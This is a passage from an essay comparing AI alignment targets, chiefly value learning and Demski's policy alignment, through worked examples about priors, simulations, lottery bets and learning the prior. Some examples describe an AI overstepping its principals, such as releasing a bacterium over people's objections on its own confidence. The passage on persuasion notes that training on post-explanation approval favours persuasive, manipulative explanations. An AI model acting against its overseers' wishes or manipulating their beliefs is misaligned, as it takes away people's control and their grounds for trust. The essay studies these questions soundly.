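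A broad prior may also mislead an AI that updates, even though such an AI can ignore worlds it knows it is not in. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, notes that we seem to live in the short period when a species either spreads beyond its planet or dies out. Living minds in such periods use a minute share of a universe's energy. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating minds that believe they are in this period. Matolcsi calculates that the simulated minds would still vastly outweigh the living ones. An AI that reasoned this way would conclude that it was probably in a simulation, and its forecast of tomorrow's rain would depend on what the simulators were doing.

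A commenter objected that a conclusion can be unintuitive without being wrong, so its unintuitiveness is weak evidence against the prior. That is fair, but few people would want an assistant to plan their day around the motives of simulators. A policy-aligned AI would respect that preference, whether or not it is mistaken.

In Demski's last example, the AI and the people it serves disagree about a plan and have no time to find out who is right. The AI wants to release a new bacterium to clean up an oil spill. Success is worth 10, an ecological disaster −100, and doing nothing 0. The AI thinks success is 95% likely, so it scores the plan at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. People think success is only 5% likely, which gives a score of −94.5. The value learner releases the bacterium and the policy-aligned AI does not.

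Which result is better depends on whose forecast is right. An outsider who thought that one of the two forecasts must be correct should favour the release only if she was more than about 95% sure that the AI's was the correct one. A policy-aligned AI effectively leaves that judgement to the people it serves, because their probabilities already reflect how much they trust it.

A value learner might also hold back, because people want a say in big decisions and their utilities should reflect this. Demski doubts that this would always be enough, since a value learner weighs that wish against everything else and may be very confident in its plan. A policy-aligned AI also needs its own beliefs, if only to estimate what people believe and want, and it can get those estimates wrong. But it will not go ahead with a plan when it knows that people would still object after considering its opinion.

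### The winning lottery ticket

Shah's best-known objection concerns an AI that has worked out the winning lottery numbers through a simulation too complicated to explain. Shah would want it to buy the ticket, even though someone without the AI's knowledge would tell it not to.

Demski replied that whether the AI should buy a lottery ticket depends on what the person thinks of its judgement. If she thinks it is usually right when it is this confident about lottery numbers, she will like the policy of buying tickets in such cases, and the AI will buy one. If she has good reason to think it unreliable, she will not want it to act on its confidence, and Demski sees no point in building an AI that would do so anyway.

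If a $1 lottery ticket could win $1 million, the person should want the AI to buy it as long as she thinks there is more than about a one-in-a-million chance that it knows the numbers. The objection has more force when the stakes are high on both sides. Suppose the AI wants to bet her $300,000 house at even odds on something it has worked out, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is right. By her probabilities, the bet loses $120,000 on average, so a policy-aligned AI turns it down. If the AI knows the answer, she has missed a certain $300,000. If the AI is unreliable and she trusts it too much, it could lose her house even though it is policy-aligned. Policy alignment protects people only from errors they suspect, and Demski's reply does not say how they should learn when to be suspicious.

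Shah would be happy with an AI that had a person's true utilities and a prior that matched the actual universe, even if it could not explain itself. Demski would not call that AI aligned, because people would have no reason to trust it and might sensibly decide to shut it down. They disagree less than this suggests, because Shah does not expect anyone to be able to build such an AI and generally favours approaches like policy alignment for practical reasons.

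### Doing better than people, and persuading them

Shah also asked how a policy-aligned AI could do better than a human. A value learner can do so by predicting more accurately, but a policy-aligned AI has to use the person's predictions. It could explain its plan until she approved, but that would change her beliefs, so the AI would be aligned with something it could manipulate.

Demski has several answers to the first part. The AI can search through far more plans than the human could and find the best one by her standards. It can use a planning program that she trusts. If she trusts a forecasting method more than her own judgement, the AI can use that method's probabilities, because she would want it to.

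Another commenter doubted that this would work even for giving advice. Suppose the person has forgotten the four-digit code to her safe, and the AI has worked out that it is 4831. By her probabilities, "the AI tells me 4831" has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping. If we instead score the action "the AI tells me the right code", we could just as well score "the AI does the right thing", which allows everything the target was meant to rule out. Demski promised to try to prove that the AI could give the answer. The formula suggests how to prove this, because the action she is judging is "the AI tells me 4831 after calculating that the code is 4831", which she will rate highly if she trusts the AI's calculations.

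However, a proposition containing everything the AI has seen and calculated may be too long for anyone to have an opinion about it. Demski suggests having people judge short descriptions of the AI's policy, but admits that even a short program can be impossible for humans to understand, and that it is unclear what would make a description faithful.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who devote themselves to helping ants. They apply their superior abilities to the tasks in front of them but never develop further, so they have no theory of infectious disease. When a terrible disease strikes the ants, the humans do not know what to do. Policy alignment would not necessarily lead to this, because ants that could form wishes might want their helpers to study whatever kills ants. But the ants could hardly approve of a quarantine in terms they understood.

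Demski did not directly answer the charge of manipulation, but the formula partly addresses it. The AI scores its actions by the person's current beliefs, so it gains nothing from changing them. She would rank "The AI talks me into a plan I now think is terrible" low unless she expected its explanations to leave her better informed. This protection still depends on her knowing which explanations would mislead her, and on the AI knowing her current ranking. If its developers estimate that ranking from the approval she gives after hearing its explanations, training will favour persuasive explanations, just as ratings of a clean screen favoured hiding the errors.

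A third commenter would combine the two targets. The AI would maximise human utility according to its own beliefs, but check with people whenever its choice was very different from what they would approve. This would stop the bacterium and probably still let the AI buy the lottery ticket. Someone would have to decide how large a difference should trigger a check, and the check does not help when there is no time to ask.

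### A prior as part of the objective

Wei Dai thought all these considerations mattered less than the question of what probabilities are. In a comment under *Policy Alignment*, Dai wrote that if probabilities measure how real each world is, the AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior, but if they measure how much Dai cares about each world, perhaps the AI should learn and use Dai's own prior.

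On the caring reading, an AI's prior weights measure how much it cares about each possible world, so its utility function specifies only part of its objective. Suppose worlds A and B look identical from the inside. One action does 1 unit of good in A and nothing in B, and another does nothing in A and 3 units of good in B. An AI that gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1 scores the actions at 0.9 and 0.3. An AI with the same utilities that gives each world a weight of 0.5 scores them at 0.5 and 1.5. The two AIs will always choose differently, because nothing they observe can bring their weights together. On this reading they have different goals, and the difference was set by whoever chose their priors.

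Demski replied to Dai that a person who is unsure what probabilities are expects good arguments to change her mind. An AI that acts from her present point of view can take this into account and look for such arguments on her behalf. But Demski was unsure whether anyone's beliefs at a single moment should guide an AI permanently.

*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), also by Matolcsi, defends a version of the caring view and treats choosing a prior as part of working out one's moral values. Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of the initial weight to worlds picked out by their simple mathematical laws, and the rest to worlds picked out in other ways, for example by how dramatic, beautiful or good they are.

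Matolcsi explains why someone with these weights would still take physics into account. Our world looks lawful, which makes it an odd place from which to influence the most dramatic world. For each of the other kinds of world, Matolcsi puts a weight of 0.1% on the idea that people in lawful-looking places can best influence it, then divides by four because such stories are contrived. A decision made here therefore has a weight of 0.1% through simple worlds and 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or about 0.025%, through all the others, so simple worlds account for 80% of the total. After further discounts, mainly because nobody knows how to help the other worlds, the share of simple worlds rises to about 99%. Matolcsi admits that the numbers are more or less invented.

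An AI with an ordinary simplicity prior would thus do almost everything that Matolcsi wants, unless something extraordinary happened. Matolcsi imagines a voice from a burning bush that says it is God, that this is the most just of all possible worlds, and that the world is full of spirits and miracles. Someone who had decided in advance to care only about mathematically simple worlds would have to ignore the voice. Matolcsi thinks ignoring it would be a mistake, and that people find simplicity appealing only because they have already seen how well it works.

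The example is a good argument against permanently building a narrow prior into an AI, but it does not depend on the caring reading, because someone who thinks probabilities are beliefs can also want an AI to keep an open mind about miracles. Matolcsi would leave the exact weights to a long period of reflection once the world is safer, and until then would mostly try to keep options open.

*PSA*, a blog post from August 2026, rejects both a simplicity prior and a caring measure. It objects that a simplicity prior seems to make people matter more if they are easier to locate in the universe, and it finds it strange that a caring measure would make our probabilities depend entirely on our preferences. The post suggests adding up what happens in every possible world without weighting the worlds, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But the total can depend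 on the order in which we add the worlds, as the post acknowledges. If no order is natural, a designer would have to choose one, and that choice would serve the same function as a prior.

### Beliefs that evidence will settle

Shah suggested that probabilities differ from utilities because new information changes probabilities but not an ideal agent's utilities. New information affects some beliefs far more than others, so this is a reason to treat different beliefs differently.

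Suppose one person thinks a new drug has a 10% chance of working and another thinks it has a 90% chance. A trial then gives 20 independent results, each twice as likely if the drug works. These results multiply the odds that it works by about a million, to roughly 117,000 to 1 for the first person and over 9 million to 1 for the second. Both should now take the drug if they need it. An AI that has seen the trial and replaces their beliefs with its own therefore makes the choice they would make after seeing it. This holds even if their probabilities measure how much they care about each possible world, because an agent that cares about several worlds also acts as if it had updated on the evidence.

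Suppose a woman tends a family shrine because she thinks there is a 20% chance that her ancestors notice. Tending it takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 10 units to her if they notice, so she puts its expected value at 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. No observation could be evidence either way about whether they notice. A value learner that puts the chance at 0.01% calculates an expected value of −0.999 and persuades her to stop. This may save her some pointless work if her 20% was a prediction. But if it reflected how much she cares about a world in which her ancestors are watching, the AI has removed something she valued and described this as correcting an error. A policy-aligned AI would leave the shrine alone, unless she trusted its opinion about ancestors more than her own.

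Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* offers a test for which kind of belief we are dealing with. Bets in money are a poor measure of how likely someone thinks hyperinflation is, because ten dollars would be worth very little if it happened. The test instead uses a happy planet that would appear far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. If someone is indifferent between the planet appearing if there is hyperinflation and it appearing with a 10% chance, she thinks hyperinflation is 10% likely. The same test works for rain or the date of some new technology.

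This method fails for questions such as how many alien civilisations there are, because one more happy planet may matter less in a universe that is already full of them. It also fails for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. Matolcsi will not give probabilities for such questions, and asks what decision depends on them. The method can separate belief from value only if we can find a prize whose worth does not depend on the answer, and such a prize is hardest to find for questions that evidence cannot settle.

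An AI could therefore act on its own beliefs about questions that evidence will settle, and on the person's beliefs about the rest. This is more attractive than applying one rule to everything, but some cases do not fit. Evidence could settle whether the bacterium is safe, but not in time. A short calculation settles the digit of pi, but by the person's own earlier reckoning, giving her the right answer may cost her $4,950. We cannot test whether we live in a simulation, but someone who takes the idea seriously may let it affect her forecast of the rain.

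### Other proposals

Several other proposals fall between the AI's beliefs and the person's, or try to avoid the choice.

| Proposal | Values | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Value learning | The person's | The AI's |
| Learning the prior | Not specified | The person's prior, updated on the AI's data |
| Extrapolated volition | What people would want after reflection | What people would believe if they knew more |
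| Policy alignment | The person's | The person's, including her trust in the AI |
| Standards for a role | Those that suit the AI's job | Whatever the standards call for |

Paul Christiano's idea of *learning the prior* comes closest to the division between testable and untestable beliefs. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the aim as getting the answers a human would give after learning from all the data that the AI has. People judge how plausible a set of notes about the world is, and how they would answer questions if the notes were true. The AI then searches for the notes with the highest value of

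log P_H(notes) + Σ log P_H(correct answer | question, notes)

This is Bayes' rule with a human prior and a machine's supply of data. Suppose every husky in a set of 100 labelled photographs is standing on snow. One set of notes identifies huskies by the white lower half of the picture, and gives each correct label a probability of 99%. Another describes huskies as large, fluffy and wolf-like, and gives each correct label 98%. The snow rule fits the photographs better by about 1 point on the log scale. But if people find the other description a thousand times as plausible, it gains about 7 points and scores higher overall, so the AI can still recognise a husky on grass. With 1,000 such photographs, the snow rule would fit better by about 10 points, which is enough to outweigh the human prior.

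Data can therefore overrule the human prior, but where there is no relevant data, the AI relies on the prior. It would keep the woman's 20% probability that her ancestors are watching, which is right if that number partly reflects a value, but if it is only a superstition, the AI inherits the superstition. The method also needs people to judge notes that may be far too long for anyone to read, so other AI systems would have to help them. *Imitative Generalisation* describes the method as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

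*Coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, changes both beliefs and values. An AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes that converged. This would correct for the doctor's ignorance of the allergy. But "knew more" has a clear meaning only for beliefs about matters of fact. Better information about alignment research should change April's donation but not Autumn's, so the AI has to tell the two cases apart before it extrapolates. If the woman's concern for her ancestors disappears during extrapolation, it may be hard to say whether she learned something or became a different person.

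*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that the extrapolation in Yudkowsky's proposal is so loosely defined that nobody can be sure it converges, or converges on a single answer. According to the post, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it came out, though nothing has replaced it. The post would define human values through evolutionary psychology, which aims to explain why people value things and when they are likely to go wrong. It acknowledges that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes, so many utility functions fit them. An evolutionary account of ancestor worship might explain why people tend shrines without settling whether an AI should let them continue.

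Recent surveys suggest little progress on extrapolated volition. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (August 2026) matched research programmes to open problems and found little evidence that bears on it. The paper first presented extrapolated volition as a possible way around five other problems, but an update later that month withdrew that claim.

The same survey lists an open problem that affects both of the main targets. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people value things defined in their own model of the world, such as trees, other people's happiness or the contentment of ghosts. Wentworth calls these *latent variables*, which are inferred within a model and never observed directly. The formula for value learning multiplies the AI's probability for a world by the person's utility for it, which requires both to describe worlds in the same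 terms. If the AI uses the person's model, its predictions may be poor. If it uses its own, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to what she values. Convincing her that the ghosts are happy would not help, because she wants them to be happy and not just to believe that they are.

Wentworth also considers asking people to rank the AI's actions directly, which is close to policy alignment. People would need to foresee the consequences of those actions, and some actions may not fit into their picture of the world. A thinker from before modern science, for example, might be unable to form a view about genetic engineering. *The Pointers Problem* leaves open how to match the parts of one model to those of another.

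Demski's suggestion of using a method that the person trusts may help here. A patient who wants to be less depressed may have only a vague idea of what depression is, and may trust a good psychiatrist to judge it better than she can. The psychiatrist can use a more detailed model, as long as the patient would agree that it describes what she cares about. This works less well for someone who cares about ghosts, because the most accurate model probably won't contain any, and she may not know what she would want then.

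*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether an AI should satisfy a person's preferences at all, which both targets assume. People build their preferences from reasons and values, often as they go along, and those preferences change with time and context. The paper instead proposes aligning each AI with standards that suit its role, such as those for a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards.

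We already expect people in some jobs to use different beliefs for different questions. A good doctor relies on medical evidence to decide which drugs are safe with penicillin, whatever the patient has read. But if an adult refuses a blood transfusion because she believes it would cost her eternal life, the doctor does not replace her belief with their own. Under a standard like this, an AI can determine whose beliefs to use without first settling whether the patient's conviction is a belief or a value. But the people who negotiate the standard will still disagree about facts as well as values, and some will want it to reflect their own view of the afterlife.
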